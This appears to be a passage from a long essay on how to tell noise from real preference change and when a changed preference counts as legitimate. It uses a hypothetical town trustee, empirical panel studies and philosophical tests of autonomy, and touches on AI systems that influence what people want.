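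Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still need to agree on which experiences are best and which physical systems produce them most efficiently. If no moral facts exist independently of people's attitudes, Forethought sees little reason to expect people with different starting points and methods of reflection to reach the same answers. If such facts exist, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but the truth may seem so alien that they don't want to act on it.

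People may come to agree more for several reasons. AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors of reasoning, which may cause much of today's moral disagreement. People who are millions of times richer may run out of selfish uses for money sooner than altruistic ones. Altruists may also save more for the future and so gradually control more resources. Forethought gives these arguments some weight, but notes that billionaires now give away only about 6% of the income their wealth could be expected to earn. People can also want unlimited resources for selfish or misguided purposes.

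The strongest argument for expecting wide agreement is that something outside people's existing values draws them together, like the independent arguments in the model of liberty and safety. The arguments for one moral view might be much stronger than those for any other, or having a good experience might incline anyone to believe it is good. Either could bring together beings with very different origins, including aliens and AI systems. Forethought considers this more plausible than an agreement that includes nearly all humans but excludes everyone else, because shared human preferences leave too many questions open. It also recommends giving extra weight to the possibility of broad agreement because more is at stake if it is true. The higher stakes are a reason to act on that possibility, but they don't make it more likely.

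People who disagree might still get most of what they want by trading. If one group wanted a pleasant human civilisation and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach. Trade helps less when groups want the same resources for incompatible purposes, and some groups might threaten to create things that others find terrible. Overall, such considerations raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of its potential to his current 5% to 10%.

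Agreement among the founder's successors would not prove that they had reflected well. The same good arguments might have persuaded them all, or they might all have read the trustee's newsletter. Forethought warns that some ideas might persuade almost anyone who considers them and then discourage further thought. The founder can rely on later judges only if she has a way to tell development from corruption at each step, and she cannot get it from the judges' approval of their own conclusions.

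## Telling noise from a real change of preference

A successor who asked for lime trees in the square two years ago now asks for plane trees. Before anyone can judge whether this is a development or a corruption, they have to establish that her preference changed. One switch is weak evidence of that, because it may be noise.

### The interval test

The trustee can tell noise from real change by repeating questions after different lengths of time. If preferences are fixed and errors are random, two answers disagree as often after two years as after ten minutes, whereas if preferences are changing, disagreement grows with the interval.

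Suppose he puts many either-or questions to the successors, and each answer misreports the preference 10% of the time. Two answers disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

d = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

The successors will therefore contradict themselves 18% of the time without changing their minds at all. The trustee can measure this rate by asking the same questions twice in a day. If answers given two years apart disagree 40% of the time, some preferences have probably reversed. Let r be the chance of that. When a preference has not reversed, the two answers disagree with probability d. When it has, they disagree with probability 1 − d, since they now match only if exactly one is wrong. The overall rate of disagreement D is

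D = (1 − r)d + r(1 − d), so r = (D − d) / (1 − 2d) = 0.22 / 0.64 ≈ 0.34.

About 34% of the preferences have reversed. The trustee would overestimate this share if he took the 40% at face value, and underestimate it if he subtracted 18 from 40. On the same numbers, about 70% of the switched answers reflect a real reversal, and about 10% of the unchanged answers hide one.

If preferences reverse at a steady random rate, disagreement grows as follows.

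| Time between answers | Disagreement if preferences are fixed | Disagreement if preferences can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 18% | 18% |
| One year | 18% | 32% |
| Two years | 18% | 40% |
| Four years | 18% | 47% |

The last column levels off at 50% because a preference that has reversed can reverse again. The trustee cannot tell from the figures why preferences reversed, whether an undirected change still represents the successors, or which preference he should serve.

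The calculation assumes that there are only two options, that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, that nobody's preference changes within a day, and that errors are as common at the later date as at the earlier one. If the successors were tired the second time and misreported 30% of their preferences instead of 10%, 34% of the answers would disagree without any change in preference. A successor who remembers what she said this morning may repeat it to seem consistent, which makes the same-day rate too low and the later change look too large. A mood that lasts a week will make disagreement rise as the interval grows from a day to a month, but not from a month to a year, so the trustee should compare at least three intervals.

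He also needs many questions. With only ten, noise alone would produce four or more disagreements about 9% of the time, but with a hundred it would almost never produce forty or more. If the successors answer at random, d is one half, the formula divides by zero, and no number of questions will reveal a change.

The amount of noise depends partly on how the trustee asks. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* describes experiments that measured people's life values twice within minutes, when a real change was very unlikely. Answers were more consistent when people picked the best and worst items from a set than when they ranked the items.

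### Two weeks of choices about kidneys

In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues collected data suited to such a test. Each hypothetical patient had eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Participants made 60 comparisons in each session. The six repeated comparisons appeared twice per session, with the features and patients in a new random order so that people would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 did so in all five.

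The response instability of 6 to 20% is the share of answers that differ from the same person's most common answer, so it corresponds to the successors' 10% misreport rate, not to the 18% disagreement between pairs. If it were all noise, pairs of answers would disagree roughly 11 to 32% of the time. Each repeated comparison appeared both minutes apart and days apart. The simplest test of whether the interval matters would compare the rates for the two intervals, but Keswani and colleagues report only a combined figure.

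They argue that the switching was more than random noise, because people switched more when they found a comparison difficult, used more features or took longer to answer. But noise around a fixed preference would also cause more switching on difficult comparisons. Under Boltzmann rationality, a founder who asks for the trees she rates lower 27% of the time when the ratings are one unit apart would do so only 5% of the time if they were three units apart. People also switched more on comparisons that divided the participants, as the smaller study *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had found.

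Keswani and colleagues tested whether people's way of deciding had changed. They fitted a simple statistical model to each participant's choices in each session to estimate how much each feature counted, then checked how well the predictions of models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 random comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, as it would if preferences were changing. But the rank correlation was only −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means longer gaps always went with less agreement.

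They divided the participants at the median on both kinds of stability.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Change over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with few features and relied increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then simplified in the same way |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in their importance |
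| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, and their importance kept shifting |

Random answers could explain why the 153 people who were unstable on both measures seem to have changed most. A model fitted to 60 noisy choices will have somewhat different feature weights each time, even if the person's preference is fixed. The measure of weight change also adds up the shifts between successive sessions, so it can only increase. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have answered more randomly or treated each comparison separately.

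Participants who were unstable on both measures were also the hardest to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points. They also trained models on a single session and tested them on later ones. For the unstable group, errors grew with the number of comparisons since training in three cases out of four. A constant amount of randomness in people's answers would make them hard to predict, but it would not make the predictions worse over time. Either these people's preferences were changing, or they were becoming more careless.

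### Fatigue or settled judgement

The participants with stable answers came to use fewer features, and Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. Weighing eight features is tiring, so mental fatigue may have led people to look only at those they cared about most. The other explanation is preference construction, or forming a preference while choosing: people may have started with a complicated view and worked out what mattered to them. A system that allocates kidneys on their behalf should ignore the simpler view if it came from fatigue and adopt it if it was their settled judgement.

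Choices alone cannot show which explanation is right. Someone who ignores the waiting list because she is tired picks the same patients as someone who has concluded that waiting time should not count. More choices would improve the estimate of how little the waiting list matters to each of them, but would not show why. A rest might help distinguish them, since a tired person should go back to using more features afterward. But Keswani and colleagues report that sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart, so the fatigue would have to be something like boredom with the task, which may persist after two days off.

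They therefore recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. If the researchers asked about the waiting list, one participant might say that need matters more than patience, and another that she had stopped reading that line. But people can be wrong about their own reasons. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them, and those with the most stable answers reported using more features than their choices suggested. They may have misjudged what influenced them, or some features may have mattered to them without often deciding a choice.

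### How far values move over years

Two weeks is too short to show how much people's values change over a lifetime. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people aged 16 to 84 for 12 years and measured how important they considered values such as security, power and benevolence. The average correlation between people's earlier and later ratings was about 0.54 when the surveys were one year apart, 0.53 at three years and 0.44 at 12 years.

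The figure of 0.54 might suggest that people's values change a great deal in a year. But noise lowers the correlation by the same proportion at every interval, whereas real change lowers it further as time passes. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021), a post on a research blog, separates the two by comparing short and long intervals. The method amounts to the formula

correlation after t years = reliability × sᵗ,

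where reliability is the correlation that repeated measurements would have if nothing had really changed, and s is the proportion of the remaining correlation that survives each year of real change.

Leijen and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their averages for one and 12 years imply a reliability of about 0.55 and an s of about 0.98. The formula then predicts 0.52 at three years, close to what they observed. On this estimate, real change is slow but accumulates, and people's underlying values after 12 years correlate at about 0.80 with the values they started with. Most of the apparent inconsistency is noise, which here includes moods and circumstances that pass within a year.

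Young people change most. In the Dutch study, the correlation over the 12 years was 0.34 for the youngest generation and 0.47 for the baby boomers. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, used two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years and found that values keep changing until about age 40. People came to care more about others and about order and tradition, and less about power and success. A correlation can miss changes that people share, because it compares their positions relative to one another. Studies this long are rare, and *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only these two studies as having taken a lifespan approach to adults' values.

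Research on opinions gives a more static picture. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how somebody answers the same question year after year:

- Active updating: yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + vₜ. Each answer starts from the previous one, so the effect of a new influence v persists.
- Settled dispositions: yₜ = U + vₜ. Each answer departs temporarily from a fixed baseline U.

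Three surveys of the same people are enough to distinguish settled dispositions from active updating. If people are updating, answers from neighbouring surveys should be more alike than answers from the first and last. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted versions of both models to 536 sets of answers from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, and the rest were unclear. The updating model fitted better in all three groups of respondents for only three questions, which were about reading newspapers, going to bars and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the home until someone removes it, so changes in the answers should last.

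However, these surveys followed people for only about four years. If opinions changed as slowly as the Dutch participants' values, the correlation would fall only from 0.53 at two years to 0.51 at four, which a study could easily miss. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) describes a similar conflict between short studies, which had suggested that lasting change is rare after youth, and longer ones, which found changes after major life transitions.

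Kiley and Vaisey's results broadly support the view that societies change mainly because new generations replace old ones. The preferences of the founder's town could therefore become quite different over a century without any successor changing her mind. The trustee needs to follow the same people over time to distinguish a change in their preferences from a change in who is answering.

### Predicting one's own change

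The founder may feel sure that her values will stay much the same. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The End of History Illusion* that people generally underestimate how much they will change. They surveyed more than 19,000 adults and compared how much people of a given age expected to change in the next decade with how much people ten years older recalled changing in the last one. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. People at a given age expected less change than those a decade older remembered. This held even for people over 50, though the difference was smaller.

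Someone who expects to change but doesn't know in which direction might still predict no change in any particular trait. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and found the same pattern. They also found that it led people to overpay for the chance to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, compared with what others would pay to see a former favourite now.

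Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, soon objected that the finding relied on people's memories of their past selves, and wrote that data on actual change would make it easier to believe. Quoidbach and colleagues had already made one such comparison, using 3,808 adults who took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between their two results was 0.52, where a lower number means more change. In the illusion study, the agreement with people's current personality was 0.51 for the personality they recalled and 0.65 for the one they predicted. People seemed to remember their past change accurately and to expect too little change in future.

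But the figure of 0.52 includes noise between two tests taken years apart, whereas participants in the illusion study gave both ratings in one sitting. If the test had a reliability of 0.80, which is Replication Index's estimate for one trait in a much older study, real change alone would give an agreement of about 0.52 / 0.80 = 0.65. People's predictions would then have been right, and their memories would have exaggerated past change. The tests and statistics differ, though, so the comparison is inconclusive. Better support for the illusion comes from a study in which 7,130 people said whether things like their favourite music and best friend had changed or would change, because people are unlikely to misremember who their best friend was.

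Later work followed the same people over time, but it measured life satisfaction instead of values. In *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020), 2,390 American adults predicted how satisfied they would be in ten years and rated their satisfaction again nine years later. Only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% had expected too much. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) replied that the average amount of change, ignoring its direction, was larger than people had predicted. Busseri and Harris found this too, with an average change of 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10 against a predicted 0.82. But when Busseri and Harris took direction into account, they found that people had on average expected too much improvement.

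Noise may explain part of that disagreement. Random ups and downs cancel out when the average counts the direction of each change, but they raise the average when it counts only the size. The founder has some reason to be less confident that her values will stay the same, but these studies don't give her a reliable estimate of how much they will change.

### Asking can change a preference, and a stable answer can hide a change

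Asking people for their reasons provides explanations that their choices alone can't, but it can also change what they prefer. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study by largely the same team as the kidney survey, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked them why. Another first said that working hours should be irrelevant, but later counted them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant.

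The trustee can check whether asking a question changes later answers by asking a randomly chosen half of the successors this year and all of them next year. If the two halves' answers next year differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier asking probably had an effect. He cannot do this with the founder alone, because he cannot know what she would have said next year if he had not asked her this year.

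She may also have had no preference before he asked. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, which covers 544 questions from ten long-term surveys, examines whether people report durable opinions or assemble their answers from whatever considerations come to mind. A successor who has never thought about trees may choose limes one day because she remembers their scent, and planes another day because she has just walked in their shade. Her answers could disagree equally often however long he waited between questions, and so look like noisy reports of a fixed preference, even though she had none.

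The opposite mistake is to assume that nothing has changed because the answers are the same. The 49 participants in the kidney study who had stable answers but unstable models may have been examples. They kept choosing the same patients in the repeated comparisons while the features behind their other choices shifted. In the town, successors might want narrow streets in year ten because neighbours meet in them, and in year forty because narrow streets cost less to pave. The trustee would get the same answer every time he asked. When paving became cheaper, the successors would ask for broad streets, and he would record a sudden change of preference decades after they had stopped caring about neighbourliness. He could have discovered the earlier change by asking whether they would still want narrow streets if broad ones cost no more.

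## Tests for whether a change of preference is legitimate

Even if the trustee establishes that the successors want something different from before, he still has to decide whether the new preference is their own. Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question about autonomy, which requires a person to act on desires that are her own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Some of the tests they have proposed concern what caused a change, and others concern who approves of it.

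### Reasons for the new preference

Under the simplest rule, a change is legitimate if new evidence or a good reason caused it. This works well for derived preferences, such as the founder's wish for a harbour, which she gave up after reading a survey of river trade. But the reason has to support the new preference as well as cause it. The news of a death put a sociable person off company, for example, but it did not support a preference for avoiding people.

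Values are harder to test in this way, because no survey can show that neighbourliness matters less than safety. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to recognise an improvement without deciding in advance which values are right. A new value may be better than an old one if it corrects an error or fills an omission. A successor who wanted the town to welcome paying guests, and now thinks it should welcome refugees too, can say what she had left out. When two values conflict, a third may explain when each should take priority. Someone torn between honesty and tact might find that both serve respect for the person she is talking to.

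Edelman and colleagues point out that a bare ranking of options cannot show whether a change of preference is legitimate, because it does not include people's reasons for holding it. In a ranking, the rejection of slavery looks like any other reordering. Some theorists therefore "launder" preferences by correcting them for bias or ignorance, but they need a standard from outside the preferences to decide what counts as bias or full information.

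The trustee could satisfy the rule and still mislead people. In his newsletter, he might report every fire in a narrow street and none in a broad one. Each report is true and gives the successors some reason to want broad streets, but he chose the reports to produce that result. The rule can also be too strict. The successor who joined the choir so that she would come to love singing had no new evidence about singing when she started, and few people would call her later love of it a corruption.

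### Who directed the change

The choir singer does better on a test proposed by Nora Ammann, who wrote the post series on the value change problem. Her workshop abstract, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, argues that values can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems increasingly affect how they change. Her criterion is self-determination, meaning how far the person directs the process and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it. She takes the word "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it describes the procedures of institutions, so she judges how someone acquired a preference, not whether the preference is good.

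In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system supplies a stream of videos about it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, but the cult's methods severely weakened Elsa's ability to stop. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley did not set out to appreciate jazz, and a system designed to make money for a company may encourage compulsive viewing.

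Daniel cannot yet say what is good about jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls reasons like his proleptic, meaning they rest on a partial grasp of a value that he hopes to understand better. Using this idea, Ammann can count deliberate growth as legitimate even when the person lacks the evidence that the first rule requires.

Ammann's test works poorly for children, who don't choose most of what forms them and can't stop it. In the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, she concedes that a strong version would make most parenting illegitimate, and says that an acceptable criterion must permit some realistic ways of raising a child. One reader described a pill that pays a million dollars and makes whoever takes it slightly more like a murderer. The person chooses freely each time, but each pill makes them more likely to take another. Another reader objected that a good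 change might be impossible to stop halfway, like crossing a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes forbid good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, unless the process let people back out.

A person may also freely choose to give up control. Suppose a successor joins a religious order that tells its members what to want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), some philosophers deny that someone in her position is autonomous, even if she joined voluntarily. Their critics reply that this view would count people as autonomous only if they live in ways the theorist already finds acceptable.

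### Approval before and after

Another test is whether the person would have approved of the change beforehand. A gambler who asks his friends to help him lose his taste for cards would pass. The test also fits a common view of rationality, outlined at the start of the dialogue with Ammann, that an agent has a reason to keep its present preferences because it will usually satisfy them less well if they change.

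One exception is a compromise. Suppose two successors want the same site, one for a harbour and the other for a market. Each values their own project at 10 and the other's at 0. If they fight over the site, each has an even chance of winning and loses 4 either way, so each expects 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1. If both soften their preferences enough to share a building that each would originally have valued at 6, both do better by their original standards and could approve of the change beforehand.

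But prior approval can rule out moral growth. Yudkowsky's abolitionists of 1800 would have vetoed the acceptance of interracial marriage.

Testing whether a person later approves of the change allows for such growth. The best-known theory of this kind is Harry Frankfurt's, on which a desire is a person's own if she wholeheartedly wants it to move her to act. A boy who hated practising the violin may be glad at thirty that his parents made him do it. But Elsa may be just as glad that the cult taught her to love jazz, so her change could pass the test too.

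Marilyn Friedman described a wife whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. The wife strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but she also strongly wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. If a desire becomes her own when a higher-level desire, such as the wish to obey, approves of it, she should suppress her dislike of washing up. Friedman thinks the wife might be more autonomous if she acted on that dislike and revised her wish to obey.

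Approval may not even be necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have many authentic traits they don't fully approve of. Killmister's *The Woody Allen Puzzle* argues that theories of endorsement have difficulty accounting for people who are alienated from something authentically theirs, and distinguishes two forms of endorsement that both contribute to autonomy. Christman's *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* considers the worry that most people lack the self-knowledge and reflective approval such theories require. If so, hardly anyone in the town would pass a test of approval, even among people whose preferences had never changed.

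Asking people afterwards can still be useful, mainly when they disapprove. Approval is weaker evidence because a process that corrupts people often leaves them content. Suppose half of all changes are legitimate, and people later approve of 95% of the legitimate changes and 90% of the corrupt ones. Approval then raises the probability that a change was legitimate from 50% to only about 51%, while disapproval lowers it to about 33%.

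### Learning how the preference arose

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a desire's history determines whether it is autonomous. Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. They require that the person did not resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

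These conditions work well for cases of hidden influence. Suppose the successors learn from the trustee's notes that he chose every story in the newsletter to make cheap buildings look attractive. If they would have resisted his influence had they known about it at the time, their admiration for those buildings is not autonomous. Elsa also fails the test if the cult's drugs prevented her from reflecting, even though she never objected.

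But the obedient wife might pass. Her upbringing may have taught her that girls should be brought up to obey, so she would see no reason to resist it. She might reflect often and carefully, but from premises that the same upbringing gave her. The test excludes her only if somebody decides that such an upbringing inhibits reflection.

The conditions can also reject preferences that seem sound. Suppose a doctor discovers that she chose medicine at seventeen because she was jealous of a cousin. She would have resisted the ambition if she had noticed where it came from, so the ambition fails the conditions, even though thirty years of treating patients have given her good reasons to love her work. Christman's more relaxed 2009 version requires that the person not be alienated from the trait, where alienation means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The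 doctor can pass this version, but it again relies on what she thinks after the change.

### Sour grapes

Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to illustrate what he called adaptive preference formation. A fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. He stops wanting them because he can't have them, not because he has learned anything about them. Elster asked how anyone could justify keeping the grapes from the fox by saying that he doesn't want them, when he stopped wanting them only because he expected to go without. If preferences adapted completely, people would be satisfied with whatever the trustee did, so their satisfaction could not help him decide what to do.

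Elster did not object to character planning, in which someone knows that her options are limited and deliberately cultivates preferences she can satisfy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three ways in Elster's work to distinguish the two, and rejects them all:

- Adaptation is a purely causal process. But character planning has causes too.
- Adaptation is unconscious. But people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and this doesn't make them less autonomous.
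- Adaptation comes from drives, while planning comes from preferences about preferences. But the obedient wife may suppress her dislike of washing up because of just such a higher preference.

Colburn argues that adaptation is objectionable because it involves covert influence, meaning that the agent is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference. The fox in the fable could hardly keep believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because he could not reach them. Someone who plans her character, by contrast, knows what she is doing and why. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, distinguishes the two by their results. Planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, but sour grapes does not, because the fox has turned against these grapes without changing his mind about what makes grapes good.

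A rule against all adaptive preferences would exclude too much. Suppose a successor goes blind, gradually stops wanting to paint and comes to love music. She did not plan this change, and it happened because her options narrowed, but the trustee would wrong her by ignoring her love of music. On Colburn's account, her new preference is legitimate if she can know exactly how it arose and still keep it. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators are willing to disregard adaptive preferences altogether.

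### Changing no more than necessary

The trustee could instead check whether a change went further than it needed to. The idea comes from AGM, a theory of belief revision named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In that theory, an agent who accepts a belief that contradicts her old ones restores consistency by giving up as little as possible. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) applies this idea to preference orders.

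Suppose the founder ranks a harbour above a market and a market above a theatre, and therefore a harbour above a theatre. Later, she ranks the theatre above the harbour. If she adds this to her two original comparisons, she gets a cycle: harbour above market, market above theatre, theatre above harbour. To keep her new preference without the cycle, she has to drop at least one of the original two.

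| Comparison she keeps | Revised ranking |
|---|---|
| Harbour above market | Theatre, harbour, market |
| Market above theatre | Market, theatre, harbour |
| Neither | Theatre above harbour, market unranked |

Her choice depends on which of the two comparisons matters more to her. If they matter equally, she gives up both.

Haret and Wallner state four postulates for such revisions. The first requires the new ranking to contain the new preference. The ranking may otherwise contain only comparisons that the agent had made directly and whatever follows from them. The founder therefore cannot rank the theatre above the market unless this follows from something she has kept. The second requires her to keep every comparison outside the conflict. If she had also ranked a park below the theatre, the park would stay last. The other two require consistency between revisions. If she once gave up "market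 above theatre" to keep "harbour above market", she should do the same when she next faces that choice.

An agent who meets the postulates provably revises her preferences as if she had a fixed order of importance among her comparisons. The last two postulates apply only if additional new information doesn't rule out any combination of old comparisons that was possible without it.

Minimal revision can reveal unexplained side effects. Suppose a pamphlet persuades the successors to rank the theatre above the harbour, and they also stop ranking the school above the racecourse. The first change did not require the second, so the trustee should ask what caused the second. But Haret and Wallner assume the new preference comes from an authoritative source and must be accepted. They do not offer their postulates as a test of legitimacy, and the postulates would make a poor one. Elsa would pass if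 the cult changed only her ranking of jazz, and Daniel would fail if his growing love of music also made him care less about money.

### Limits on whoever influences the change

Kanwal and Tran propose conditions on an AI system that affects what people want, and they apply equally well to the trustee. The system may influence a person's preferences only if their course over time meets five conditions:

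- **Inner coherence:** conflict between her wants, goals, commitments and values stays within a limit.
- **Reflective endorsement:** judged by the preferences she has at the end, her dissatisfaction with the whole course stays within a limit.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity:** factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences are not expected to grow.
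- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it protects her ability to shape her own future.

Reflective endorsement is the test of later approval with a fixed date for the judgment. Epistemic integrity restates part of the test of evidence, but it covers only matters of fact, not moral disagreement. Inner coherence resembles the coherence that Bovens found in character planning. Empowerment is close to Ammann's requirement that a person be able to change course, although she does not make the strength of that requirement depend on uncertainty.

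Bounded influence is the main addition, because the older philosophical tests set no limit on the amount of change. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the preferences expected under the system's policy and those expected under the baseline. The system must satisfy

sum over t of Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ for every t,

where B limits the total and δ the gap at any one time. Suppose the successors would rate brick buildings at 5 out of 10 without the newsletter, but with it their ratings rise to 6, 7 and 8 over three years. The gaps are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. If B is 5, the trustee has gone too far, however pleased the successors are.

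The total counts a gap again every year it lasts. If a teacher raises a child's liking for books by one point and the change lasts sixty years, it adds 60 to the total, but a swindler who shifts someone's preferences by five points for one year adds only 5. The second limit would stop the swindler if δ were below 5. Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so it allows a sudden shift within δ.

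Choosing a baseline is also difficult. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor's influence with a human tutor's. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's preferences are already developing under discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases, protecting a person's agency may require intervention.

### The tests applied to five people

Consider five people in the town:

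- A merchant learns from a survey that river trade is unlikely, and stops wanting a harbour.
- A toll-keeper thinks the bridge toll is fair. A neighbour argues that it falls mainly on the poor, and he now wants to abolish it.
- A labourer whom the council has always denied a vote no longer wants one. She has come to believe, wrongly, that the council decides nothing important, and she hasn't noticed why she stopped caring.
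- A clerk who sings in the choir starts watching a feed of accurate cooking videos, which a system selects to keep him watching. A year later he would rather watch than sing, although he still thinks of himself as a singer.
- A bookkeeper suspects that nursing would be worthwhile, trains as a nurse and comes to love it. She also cares less than before about money and quiet evenings.

All five say they are content. The verdicts below come from applying the rules to these invented cases.

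| Test | Merchant: fact | Toll-keeper: argument | Labourer: deprivation | Clerk: feed | Bookkeeper: vocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence or reasons | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Self-determination | Pass | Pass | Fail | Unclear | Pass |
| Earlier approval | Pass | Unclear | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Later approval, including reflective endorsement | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
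| No resistance to the history | Pass | Pass | Unclear | Unclear | Pass |
| Not sour grapes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Minimal revision | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Inner coherence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Bounded influence | Unclear | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Unclear |
| Epistemic integrity | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Empowerment | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

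The tests conflict most in the clerk's case. The feed took no options away from him and showed him nothing false, and only one of his rankings changed. But he had no reason to prefer videos to singing, and would not have agreed to the change when he first opened the feed. The result of the history test is unclear, because he might not have resisted the change even if he had understood how the system chose the videos.

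The labourer passes the bounded influence test because the baseline already includes her exclusion, so her preferences have not moved away from it. She also passes the coherence test, because giving up the wish for a vote ended a conflict between what she wanted and what she could have. The bounded influence test also cannot distinguish the merchant from the clerk if their preferences have moved equally far.

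The trustee would reject the bookkeeper if he required a pass on every test, because the new vocation changed more than it had to, but he would accept all five people if he required only one pass. The self-determination test comes closest to what most people would probably say about the five. This is weak support for it, since the clerk and the bookkeeper closely resemble the cases Ammann used to explain it.

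### Approving of the process

Neither the earlier nor the later self has clear authority to approve a change of preference. The change itself has shaped the later self's judgment, but if the trustee relies on the earlier self, old preferences can block any change that would correct them. Requiring approval from both selves would only make change harder. Kanwal and Tran discuss a similar rule from Carroll and colleagues, which accepts only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences in question. They expect that following this rule would often mean doing nothing.

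One reply is that people should approve of the process, not the result. Before the argument, the toll-keeper would have opposed abolishing the toll, but he might have approved of listening to neighbours who disagreed with him. He could therefore have authorised a change whose outcome he would have rejected. Ammann also prefers to judge the process, because she sees no neutral way to judge the values people adopt.

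This allows for growth, but a process can also change which processes people approve of. Elsa may have come to admire the cult's methods as well as jazz. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a regress in which manipulation can taint a person's judgement of her desires, so that judgement needs another to check it, and so on. Christman and Mele respond with conditions on the reflection itself, such as freedom from distorting factors or an adequate causal history. These conditions can stop the regress, but somebody still has to decide what counts as distortion, and the person's own approval cannot settle that.

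The founder's answer may also depend on how the trustee describes the process. "Talking to neighbours" covers both argument and flattery, and she might approve of the first but not the second. A detailed enough description would reveal what the process leads to, and she would be judging the result again. Sometimes there is no view to consult, as with a small child who has no settled view of education.

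The trustee can avoid some of these difficulties by investigating facts. He could tell a randomly chosen half of the successors how he selected the stories in his newsletter. If admiration for cheap buildings faded only in that half, the influence probably depended on concealment, and Colburn's objection would apply. Disclosure alone is not enough, because the clerk may know exactly how the feed works and still keep watching. The trustee could ask the clerk to try a month without the feed, then see whether he managed it and what he wanted at the end.

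These checks are most useful when an influence has a source that the trustee can reveal or interrupt. They help less if each generation likes slightly taller houses than the last, because the trustee then has no hidden purpose to disclose and no feed to switch off.

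## Whether undirected drift still speaks for the agent

The successors increasingly like tall houses, but this change in taste has neither a bad cause that the trustee could object to nor a good reason that he should respect. He still has to decide whether the town should have towers.

Changes like this have causes. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, cite earlier work that lists habit, satiation, maturation, conditioning and social influence, among others. They also explain that research on self-control is little help because it concerns problems such as smoking, where it is clear what the person should do. There is no similarly clear answer to how tall a house should be.

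### What information cannot settle

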